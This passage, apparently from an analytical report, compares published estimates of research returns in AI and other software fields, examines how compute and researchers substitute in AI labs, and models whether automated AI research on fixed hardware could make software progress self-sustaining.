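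The two estimates for computer vision differ mainly because Ho and Whitfill counted papers and Erdil and colleagues counted authors. If everything else in the calculations was the same, log growth was about 14 percent higher for papers than for authors, which lowered r from 1.44 to 1.26. This difference is small compared with either interval.

The choice of input has a larger effect on the estimate for language models. If efficiency grew by about 1 log point a year, an r of 1.89 implies that the number of papers grew by roughly 0.53 log points a year, well below the 0.86 for laboratory staff. The interval of 1.07 to 3.21 lies above 1, but it does not account for uncertainty about whether papers are the right measure. Ho and Whitfill's alternative calculation, which uses OpenAI's staff and computing budget, gives a lower value.

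### Adjusting the estimates for automated research

All these estimates describe human researchers with growing amounts of compute, so a forecast for AI researchers with a fixed amount of hardware has to adjust for the difference.

In a March 2025 report, Eth and Davidson compared efficiency doubling times in several fields with the growth of research inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists their estimate of r as 1 to 4, with no central value. They consider efficiency only part of software progress, because better software also lets AI systems take on new tasks and do existing ones better. On that view, an r based on efficiency alone leaves out some of what researchers produced. They concluded that returns could well be high enough for automated research to overcome diminishing returns.

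Epoch AI had drawn a more cautious conclusion from much of the same evidence. The disagreement is partly about whether to favor good data or relevant data. Chess has the most detailed record, and its estimate of r is below 1. The estimates for computer vision and language models are above 1, and these fields are much closer to the research that AI companies do, but their data are poor.

In August 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They started from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and made five adjustments:

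| Reason for the adjustment | Direction | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes it possible to train a more capable model | Up | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains that training efficiency leaves out | Up | 4 |
| The supply of compute for experiments would stop growing | Down | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get larger machines that open up new, easy improvements | Down | 1.7 |
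| Returns diminish faster as software approaches its physical limits | Down | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is the largest. Davidson and Houlden judge that a doubling of training efficiency, when used to build a better model, is equivalent to two doublings of running efficiency, so they multiply r by two. For the fourth adjustment, they replace the nine-month doubling time for computer vision with the slower rate that OpenAI researchers found by matching AlexNet's accuracy. Because that accuracy is a fixed target, the slower rate should exclude some of the improvements that became possible only on larger machines.

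The final value of r is close to the starting value only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The two upward adjustments together almost triple r, and the three downward ones cut the result by about 70 percent. None of the five is based on a precise measurement. Without the first adjustment, for example, r would already be about 0.85 after the fourth, before the final reduction.

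Davidson and Houlden account for uncertainty by letting r be up to a factor of three above or below 1.2, a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They chose this range by judgment, so it is not a statistical interval.

### The published estimates together

Two estimates from 2026 use staff growth at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate an r of 1 but publish no range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates an r of 1.07. Its simulations vary both growth rates and give a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, with r above 1 in 56 percent of cases.

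| Source | Field | r | Range | Research input | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | Fishtest tests | Maximum likelihood |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) | Authors | Bayesian |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) | Authors | Bayesian |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) | Authors | Bayesian |
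| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) | Authors | Bayesian |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 | Growth of inputs by field | Simple ratio |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 (judgment) | Authors in computer vision | Adjusted estimate |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | Papers | Bayesian |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | Papers | Bayesian |
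| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | none given | Total research effort | Simple ratio |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | Laboratory staff | Simple ratio with simulations |

Only the statistical intervals for SAT solvers and for language models with papers as the input lie entirely above 1, and both leave out important uncertainty about the data. The interval of 0.45 to 2.52 in the last row is probably more realistic than most of the others because it allows for errors in both efficiency growth and labor growth. But it assumes that staff is the right measure of input, and its efficiency and staff figures cover different years.

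### Why the fields differ

The estimates for these fields are based on different kinds of efficiency. Those for chess, SAT solvers and linear programming are based on the computing time needed to run the program. The computer vision estimate is for training, and the reinforcement learning estimate is for the amount of practice a system needs. But these differences cannot explain most of the variation, since the three estimates for running efficiency are 0.83, 1.08 and 3.54.

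Small errors in counting researchers affect estimates much more in old fields, where the number of authors grows slowly, than in new ones. The simple ratio for SAT solvers divides efficiency growth of 0.35 log points a year by author growth of 0.08. If the true growth in research were 0.03 higher, the ratio would fall from 4.2 to 3.1. The same change in computer vision would lower the ratio only from 1.45 to 1.39.

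The choice of test problems also affects the estimates. Some algorithms reduce how quickly computing time rises with problem size, so they save far more on large problems than on small ones. Progress can also be faster on a narrow set of problems than across the field. A single efficiency figure for SAT solvers or linear programming averages over these differences, so a different selection of problems could give a different r.

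Some of the variation may be real, since good ideas for improving chess engines, logic solvers and language models need not run out at the same rate. But with one estimate per field and such wide ranges, we can't tell how much is real and how much comes from measurement.

### Which fields get measured

An average across these fields would not be a good estimate for software in general. The mean of the five values from Erdil and colleagues is 1.69, but it falls to 1.23 without SAT solvers. More importantly, the five fields are not a random sample. Bloom and colleagues chose their cases mainly by whether data were available, and Erdil and colleagues needed fields in which someone had already measured progress.

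The average is probably biased upwards, because researchers are more likely to write a paper about algorithmic progress in a field that has had a lot of it. A chess engine that stopped improving would lose developers and testers, and nobody would keep a ten-year record of its gains. Fields with low returns, where many people worked for years and achieved little, are therefore likely to be missing.

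The bias could also run in the other direction. Fields with established benchmarks tend to be popular and so attract newcomers quickly. If many newcomers contribute little, the author count grows faster than useful research, and the estimate of r is too low. Selecting fields by available data is therefore a reason to distrust the average, but it doesn't show how to correct it.

The relevant r for AI companies is the one for their own research. More estimates from unrelated kinds of software would help only if returns in those fields were a good guide to returns in AI. The estimates for the chess engine and the logic solvers already differ by a factor of four, which suggests that returns in one field may be a poor guide to returns in another.

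### How much the agreement is worth

Apart from SAT solvers, the central estimates lie fairly close together, between 0.8 and 1.9. Many of them share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence that r is near or slightly above 1 than it would be if they were independent.

Both Bayesian estimates for computer vision and Davidson and Houlden's starting point rely on the same ImageNet estimate of efficiency growth, so an error in it would affect all three. The ImageNet estimate also supplies a sixth of the efficiency estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If efficiency in computer vision doubled every 18 months instead of every 9, the two Bayesian estimates would fall by roughly half, to about 0.7 and 0.6, and Davidson and Houlden's starting point would also fall.

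The estimates for language models also overlap. Cunningham and colleagues rely on the study of 231 language models for efficiency growth, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives that study the same weight as the ImageNet estimate. An error in how the language-model study treats data quality or scale would affect both papers. Later papers that quote earlier estimates add no new measurements. Chan and colleagues, for example, should be no more confident in the range of 1.2 to 1.9 they report than in Ho and Whitfill's calculations.

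The methods overlap too. All the estimates assume that the Jones law describes research well, and most assume that one average growth rate adequately summarizes progress. The chess estimate is the lowest in the table and the most independent, because it does not make the second assumption and uses its own efficiency data and measure of input.

The estimates based on authors, papers and staff all leave out experimental compute, so they could all be too high even if they agree closely.

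## How much of the progress came from compute rather than people?

Most of the progress probably came from compute. Compute accounts for about three quarters of the growth in OpenAI's research input since late 2022, according to figures collected by Ho and Whitfill. Under a standard assumption about how researchers and compute combine, doubling the number of researchers without adding compute would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by only about 25 percent.

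### Two inputs that grew together

OpenAI's staff has grown by 0.85 log points a year, and Ho and Whitfill estimate that its compute has grown by 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year. They estimate that the training efficiency of language models has grown by 1.1 log points a year, or threefold.

These numbers fit equally well whether staff or compute for experiments produced all the progress. r is 1.1 divided by 0.85, or 1.29, if it was all due to staff, and 1.1 divided by 1.3, or 0.85, if it was all due to compute. The two explanations predict different results if OpenAI doubled its staff without buying more chips. Efficiency would eventually rise about 2.5-fold under the first explanation and not at all under the second.

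When an analysis leaves out one cause, another cause that grew alongside it gets the credit, a problem statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, found this problem in studies of the whole US economy. Research capital, such as laboratories, instruments and computers, grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1968 and 2019, while research labor grew by 2.1 percent. They conclude that ideas have not become harder to find as such, but that finding them takes increasingly sophisticated equipment. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they measure ideas by patent applications, which can also rise when companies patent more readily.

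### Adding compute to the equation

To include compute, let research input I depend on both research labor L and experimental compute K. Its growth is then a weighted average of the growth in each:

g_I = s g_K + (1 − s) g_L

The weight on compute, s, is the percentage by which research input rises when compute rises by 1 percent and staff stays the same. The weights on compute and staff add up to 1, so doubling both doubles research input. This assumption does not restrict the model, because the duplication parameter λ already covers cases where doubling research input less than doubles the rate of progress.

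Nobody can observe s directly, but Cunningham and colleagues prove that it equals compute's share of research spending if companies minimize their costs. Suppose a laboratory spends $200 million on experimental compute and $100 million on researchers. If an extra dollar bought more research when spent on compute, the laboratory would move money from salaries to chips until an extra dollar bought the same amount of research either way. Increasing compute by 1 percent costs $2 million and increasing staff by 1 percent costs $1 million, so the extra compute must add twice as much research. The weights on compute and researchers are therefore two thirds and one third, the same as their shares of spending.

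Ho and Whitfill took their shares from OpenAI's 2024 budget. The company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute 59 percent of the total. When they counted only research staff, added pay in shares and included a wider range of research costs, compute's share rose to about 75 percent. They used the average, 0.67:

g_I = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

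Compute contributes 0.87 of the 1.15 log points and staff 0.28. Dividing efficiency growth of 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

The estimate of r hardly depends on compute's exact share of research spending, because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. With a compute share of 59 percent, r is 0.99, and with 75 percent it is 0.93. Equipment makes up a much smaller share of spending in research generally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites US data in which labor makes up about 70 percent of research spending, and even with that split, OpenAI's growth rates would give an r of only 1.12.

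The growth rate of compute is a larger source of error. Ho and Whitfill based it on OpenAI's yearly spending, and a dollar buys more computing each year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year, or 0.26 log points. If Ho and Whitfill's growth rate of 1.3 log points a year does not already allow for cheaper computing, then compute grew by about 1.56 log points a year and r falls to 0.83.

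The proof about spending shares also assumes that companies can buy as much as they want at the going price. If a laboratory can't get enough chips, an extra chip is worth more to it than it costs, so compute's spending share understates its weight. If good researchers are scarce, compute's spending share overstates its weight. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even when companies don't minimize costs, their budgets still show what they believe an extra researcher or chip would add. But the shares here describe one company in one year, while its budget was changing quickly.

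In a comment on an essay by Henry Josephson, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that once AI systems do all the research, the rate of progress will depend on the square root of experimental compute and the fourth root of the number of researchers working in parallel. Those exponents give compute two thirds of the combined weight. Survey answers gathered for *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI development, imply that compute's share is a little under 0.6. Both estimates are based on opinion, but they agree with the budget.

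### What more researchers could achieve alone

The figure of 0.96 applies when people and compute grow together, whereas forecasts of automated research usually hold the stock of chips fixed.

The simplest model for that case is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use to describe how inputs combine:

I = K^s L^(1 − s)

If K stays fixed, g_I is (1 − s) g_L. With s at two thirds, each doubling of labor produces a third of a doubling of research input, so the return to labor alone is a third of r. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for r then implies a return to labor alone of about 0.32.

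They apply the same discount to their estimates based on paper counts, because they think papers reflect both people and compute. The estimate falls from 1.89 to about 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1, with the upper bound falling from 3.21 to 1.07.

The estimate of 0.63 is probably too high if papers mainly track the number of people, because the calculation behind 1.89 then leaves out compute. If efficiency grows by 1.1 log points a year, the implied growth in papers is 0.58. Using that as labor growth and adding compute growth of 1.3 with a weight of two thirds gives an r of 1.04 and a return to labor alone of about 0.35, close to the result based on OpenAI's staff numbers.

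The next table repeats the calculation for a range of published efficiency estimates, using OpenAI's growth in staff and compute throughout.

| Efficiency growth (log points a year) | Ratio counting only staff | r counting staff and compute | Return to labor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 (2.5-fold) | 1.08 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 1.10 (3-fold) | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 1.79 (6-fold) | 2.11 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
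| 2.30 (10-fold) | 2.71 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

In every row, the ratio that counts only staff is about four times the return to labor alone. Most of that gap comes from assuming that researchers could have made the same progress without any extra compute, which is the difference between 0.96 and 0.32. The faster growth of compute explains only the difference between 1.29 and 0.96. A better count of researchers would therefore do little to fix the ratio.

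The return to labor alone is also much more sensitive than r to compute's share of spending. It is 0.40 if compute's share is 59 percent and 0.23 if the share is 75 percent. If the share is two thirds, efficiency would have to be growing about 31-fold a year for the return to labor to reach 1, three times as fast as the highest estimate in the table.

### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

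In a Cobb-Douglas model, people can always make up for a lack of compute, although it takes more and more of them. This assumption might be too pessimistic, because researchers with little compute can design experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and fix inefficient code. But it might also be too optimistic, because machine learning is an experimental subject and researchers eventually have to run experiments, which takes compute.

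The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Here it is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. A σ of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which each input's share of spending stays constant when prices change. Inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

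A more general function allows any value of σ:

I = [s K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − s) L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Suppose compute K, labor L and research input I all start at 1, and labor then grows without limit while compute stays fixed. If σ is above 1, labor eventually accounts for almost all research input, and its return approaches the full r. If σ is exactly 1, the return to labor stays at (1 − s) r. If σ is below 1, research input approaches a ceiling of (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ)), and the return to more labor falls to zero.

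This ceiling is the greatest possible speedup in algorithmic progress if progress is proportional to research input. Davidson (2025) calculated it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* using equal weights on labor and compute. The last column uses Ho and Whitfill's weight for compute instead.

| σ | Greatest speedup, compute weight 0.5 | Greatest speedup, compute weight 0.67 |
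|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Estimates from other parts of the economy mostly lie in the top half of this table. Epoch AI researchers pointed to a σ of about 0.7 for US manufacturing, and Growiec and colleagues put σ between research capital and research labor at 0.7 to 0.8. With equal weights, values in that range would cap the speedup at 5 to 16 times, however many researchers joined.

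Davidson considers a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he prefers a σ between 0.83 and 1. One reason is that economic studies typically observe the ratio of labor to capital changing about twofold, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Another is that most studies cover short periods, and companies given more time reorganize their work to suit whichever input is plentiful. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

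These are good reasons to distrust a value of σ estimated from factories, but they aren't evidence for a better one. The estimate of the greatest speedup comes from Davidson's own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, so using it to infer σ mostly restates a judgment about the answer. Values of σ between 0.83 and 1 also give different results sooner than Davidson suggests. With equal weights on labor and compute, a thousandfold increase in labor speeds up research 32-fold if σ is 1 but only 10-fold if σ is 0.83, whereas Davidson expects similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold.

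Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. Their data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024 give 27 observations, each of one company in one year. If companies minimize costs, the definition of σ leads to an equation that a standard regression can estimate:

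ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during the decade, and the laboratories increased their compute per employee proportionally more than relative prices changed. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 when they allowed for errors in the data.

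This equation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But frontier models grew enormously over the decade, and an experiment that was informative about a 2014 model may reveal little about a 2024 one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the second input is the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory can run:

E = x K/T

T is the compute used to train the laboratory's models, and x allows for learning from smaller runs. A laboratory with equal amounts of research and training compute can run one full-sized experiment, or 1,000 if runs a thousandth of the size are just as informative. Adding ln T to the regression lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers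 without adding frontier-sized experiments would achieve nothing.

The two results come from the same spending decisions. Compute got cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories shifted spending towards it, as they would if compute could replace researchers. Frontier-sized experiments got more expensive relative to researchers, because models grew faster than compute prices fell. Laboratories still shifted spending towards these experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't replace them.

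Combined with Ho and Whitfill's figures, a σ of 2.58 would make the long-run return to labor alone 0.96, and a σ of zero would make it zero. Whitfill and Wu's results stayed qualitatively the same when they changed the years, companies and data sources. The disagreement between the two values of σ therefore comes from how they define the input, and small improvements to the data would not remove it.

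One test favors counting frontier-sized experiments over using raw compute. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed drastically. This test is only convincing if one of the two versions is correct, because if both are wrong, adding a variable can make the estimate worse.

The data on research compute are also too poor to settle the matter. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that fraction to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, even though the second version needs to explain changes in that number. It also means training compute appears on both sides of the regression, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is partly automatic.

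The one-third figure is hard to reconcile with an Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90 percent went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. The sources probably define training differently. A constant error in the fraction would not affect σ, but nobody knows whether the fraction was constant from 2014 to 2024.

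Many of the wage figures are rough estimates as well. Laboratories that decide to train much larger models may also bid up researchers' wages, so the regression can conflate the effect of prices with the effect of that decision. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. As recently as October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* named experimental compute as a possible bottleneck but left it for future research.

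An experiment would be more informative than additional company accounts. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice of both. If doubling both would help far more than doubling either alone, then σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is low.

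### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

The discount for fixed compute assumes that a fixed stock of chips can run a fixed number of experiments. Davidson objects that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. They can also run more AI researchers. If experiments and AI researchers increase in the same proportion, so does total research input, whatever σ is. The relevant return would then be 0.96 instead of 0.32.

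Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ, 2.58, would also change, because the price of an experiment would have fallen faster than the price of compute. For example, if efficiency grew twice as fast as the ratio of wages to compute prices, the corrected σ would be about 1.5, which would still make researchers and experiments substitutes, but weaker ones.

Better algorithms do not reduce the compute needed for experiments sized in proportion to frontier training runs. When algorithms improve, developers usually train a better model with the same compute, so an experiment at 1 percent of that scale still takes 1 percent of that compute. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, efficiency improves research runs and training runs equally, so it cancels out of K/T, the ratio of research compute to training compute. With fixed hardware, a laboratory could run more of these experiments only by making its largest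 training runs smaller.

How much this matters depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Davidson argues that researchers may be able to learn from runs that use an ever smaller fraction of a laboratory's compute. That would raise x, which Whitfill and Wu assume is constant. Their assumption would be wrong if AI researchers became better than people at extrapolating. There is some precedent for extrapolating this way, since OpenAI predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from runs that used a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But predicting how a known design will perform at a larger scale is easier than predicting which of several new designs will be best.

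Davidson also argues from history that near-frontier experiments are not essential to algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it once could, yet algorithmic progress apparently has not slowed.

This argument is weaker for individual companies. As one commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out, a company that raises its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments at a thousandth of the scale. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 support this. If experiments and other research runs used nine times as much compute as the final runs, OpenAI could have run 900 experiments, each using 1 percent of the compute of all the final runs together. A global shortage of frontier-sized experiments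 may therefore have had little effect on the companies that made the most progress.

### Have people and compute grown too unevenly?

Another objection is based on the different growth rates of compute and labor. A commenter on Davidson's essay estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has increased by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012, while the labor devoted to frontier research has increased by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labor would have become a hard limit, and more compute would be nearly useless without more people.

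Laboratories spend more on research compute than on researchers, and they keep asking for more compute. This is hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.71. At that value, a 10,000-fold rise in compute per researcher would reduce spending on compute relative to salaries by a factor of about 40. A laboratory that had once spent $9 on compute for every $1 on salaries would now spend about 22 cents for every $1 on salaries.

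This is strong evidence against a low σ between researchers and raw compute. It is much weaker evidence about frontier-sized experiments, because their number has not risen by anything like eight orders of magnitude and may have fallen. As its models grow, a laboratory must spend more on compute just to run the same number of experiments at the same relative scale, so we would expect compute budgets to rise even if people could not replace experiments at all.

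The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether researchers need experiments at near-frontier scale. If small runs are good enough, fixed hardware limits progress only mildly. If they are not, the return to labor alone could be even lower than the 0.32 implied by the Cobb-Douglas model.

### Which discoveries needed large experiments?

The history of individual innovations offers some evidence of how much progress depended on compute. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimated the compute used in the experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2. Nine used a negligible amount, mostly because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so checking them does not require a full training run.

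The compute behind each of the other innovations grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38), or 0.93 log points. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money on each innovation. This could mean that new ideas need larger experiments, but it could equally be that researchers used more compute because they had more.

In some ways, these figures understate the compute that research requires, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and many later tests at larger scale. The figures also cover only innovations in openly documented models. In another way, they overstate the compute required, since researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer.

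In the XLab study *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. They then estimated how many times more compute a model would need to perform as well without each innovation, basing most of these estimates on the original papers.

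| Innovation | Estimated saving in training compute | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20- to 50-fold | Compute-dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7- to 11-fold | Compute-dependent |
| Sparse attention | 4.8- to 7-fold | Compute-dependent |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.7-fold | Compute-independent |
| Layer normalization | 1.67-fold | Compute-independent |

Sparse attention makes each piece of text refer back to only some of the earlier pieces. Rotary position embeddings represent word order, and layer normalization keeps the values inside a network in a stable range.

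Josephson, a co-author, estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. Josephson says the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to find and validate, which would make it harder for software progress to continue on fixed hardware.

The study's experiments support only part of this. Researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one innovation at a time. Sparse attention made the smaller model about half as efficient as its unmodified version, but the larger model came within 4 percent of its unmodified version's efficiency. With multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when running, the smaller model was 0.67 times as efficient as its unmodified version and the larger was 0.93 times as efficient. Both trends fit the idea that some innovations improve efficiency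 only in larger models, but neither innovation improved it at the sizes tested.

Rotary embeddings, layer normalization and a faster implementation of attention were classed as compute-independent, but together they cut compute needs by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger one. If that decline continued, these innovations would save little compute in a frontier model. The experiment can't show whether it would, because it used only two small models and a fixed number of training steps.

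Greenblatt's main criticism is that researchers can discover innovations that help at large scale without running large experiments. The Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all came from experiments of around 10^19 operations, roughly seven orders of magnitude fewer than a current frontier training run uses. Barnett gives a similar figure for the Transformer, whose inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations for all the experiments in their paper, on a machine with eight chips. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent innovations in small experiments.

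Greenblatt is right that these examples do not show that finding new ideas requires large experiments. But they are famous successes, and large gains are probably the easiest to notice in small runs. Some ideas that looked good at small scale presumably failed later, and a laboratory could not distinguish them from the successes without large tests. Josephson adds that "small" experiments are now bigger. Leading laboratories routinely run experiments on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more compute than most outside researchers can use.

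### What if training compute stopped growing?

Davidson replies to Josephson that fixed hardware could slow progress even if researchers could find every idea in small experiments, because many ideas save more compute in larger models. If growth in training compute kept increasing the value of new algorithms, returns would diminish faster once that growth stopped.

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency assume that this does not happen. They use a model in which capability C is the product of efficiency and training compute T:

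C = A × T

A doubling of efficiency is then worth the same at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, as in the usual model. Raising A from 10 to 20 adds nothing, because the training runs are too small to benefit. With T fixed, capability cannot exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

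As long as T stays above A, the two models give the same results. Someone who measured progress only while training compute was growing quickly would get the same g_A and r from either. The models would differ only after compute stopped growing, which is the situation that forecasts of software-driven progress describe.

In retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the measured gain since 2012 depended on scale. This rules out the usual model as an accurate description of the past, but it does not establish the extreme model, in which algorithms eventually stop helping.

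Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why the past might be misleading. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year and had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a small training run. If compute stopped growing, they could redirect their research toward such methods, a response economists call directed technical change. University groups with limited hardware already do this to some extent.

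Under US export controls, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on better chips for a version of Llama 3.1 that performed no better. This shows that a company short of chips can find ways to train with much less compute. However, several of DeepSeek's methods, including mixture of experts, work best in large models, so its success is not evidence that progress could continue without scale.

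According to Gundlach and colleagues, gains that did not depend on scale averaged only 0.09 to 0.23 log points a year. Laboratories that redirected their research toward such gains would have to find them 5 to 12 times as fast as in the past to keep efficiency growing at 1.1 log points a year without larger training runs.

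## When would the measured returns make software progress self-sustaining?

In the simplest model, where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, software progress sustains itself if r is above 1. Published estimates don't settle whether it is, and they are based on human researchers whose compute was growing. Two models from 2026 replace the single threshold with conditions that also depend on how capable AI systems become.

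### Deriving the threshold

The derivation starts from the Jones law of motion:

g_A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI systems do all its research. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research input is then proportional to efficiency, so I = kA for some constant k, and the law becomes:

g_A = θ k^λ A^(λ − β)

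The growth rate rises as efficiency rises if λ is larger than β, which means that r, or λ/β, is above 1. The growth rate stays constant when r is exactly 1, so progress is exponential, and it falls when r is below 1.

The derivation leaves out experimental compute. If a shortage of compute limits research, the return to labor alone has to exceed 1 for software progress to sustain itself. Eth and Davidson estimated from historical data that r is between 1 and 4, but lowered their best guess to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware.

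*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, while the number of researchers only doubles.

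If each doubling instead requires 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, at which point the model predicts infinite efficiency. The value of r is 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second.

### How quickly progress would accelerate or fade

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. Replacing β with λ/r gives the doubling-time formula:

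next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

Eth and Davidson ignore duplication between researchers, which amounts to setting λ to 1, so their multiplier is 2^(1/r − 1). They suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

With r at 0.7, the multiplier is 2^0.43, or 1.35, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. The first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r at 3, the multiplier is 0.63, and the first five take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, so an infinite series of doublings would take about 81 days in total.

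Progress can therefore be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. In the example with r at 0.7, efficiency rises 32-fold in 300 days, while most central estimates of recent growth are between twofold and tenfold a year. But that speed comes mainly from the assumption that the first doubling takes only a month. Eth and Davidson put the recent doubling time at about six months and roughly guess that automation would shorten it to one or two months. If the first doubling still took six months, efficiency would take 14 months to quadruple.

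λ determines how much each doubling changes the pace. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden account for duplicated work and a fixed supply of experimental compute. Under their central assumptions, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only 23 percent, so 0.3 replaces λ in the formula.

| r | Doubling-time multiplier, λ = 1 | Doubling-time multiplier, 0.3 in place of λ |
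|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

With the lower value, progress accelerates more slowly when r is above 1 and fades more slowly when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, efficiency rises 256-fold in the first 11 months, compared with 32-fold in the first 10 months under the higher value. Over a year or two, the starting speed can matter more than whether r is above or below 1.

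### How soon would progress be ten times as fast?

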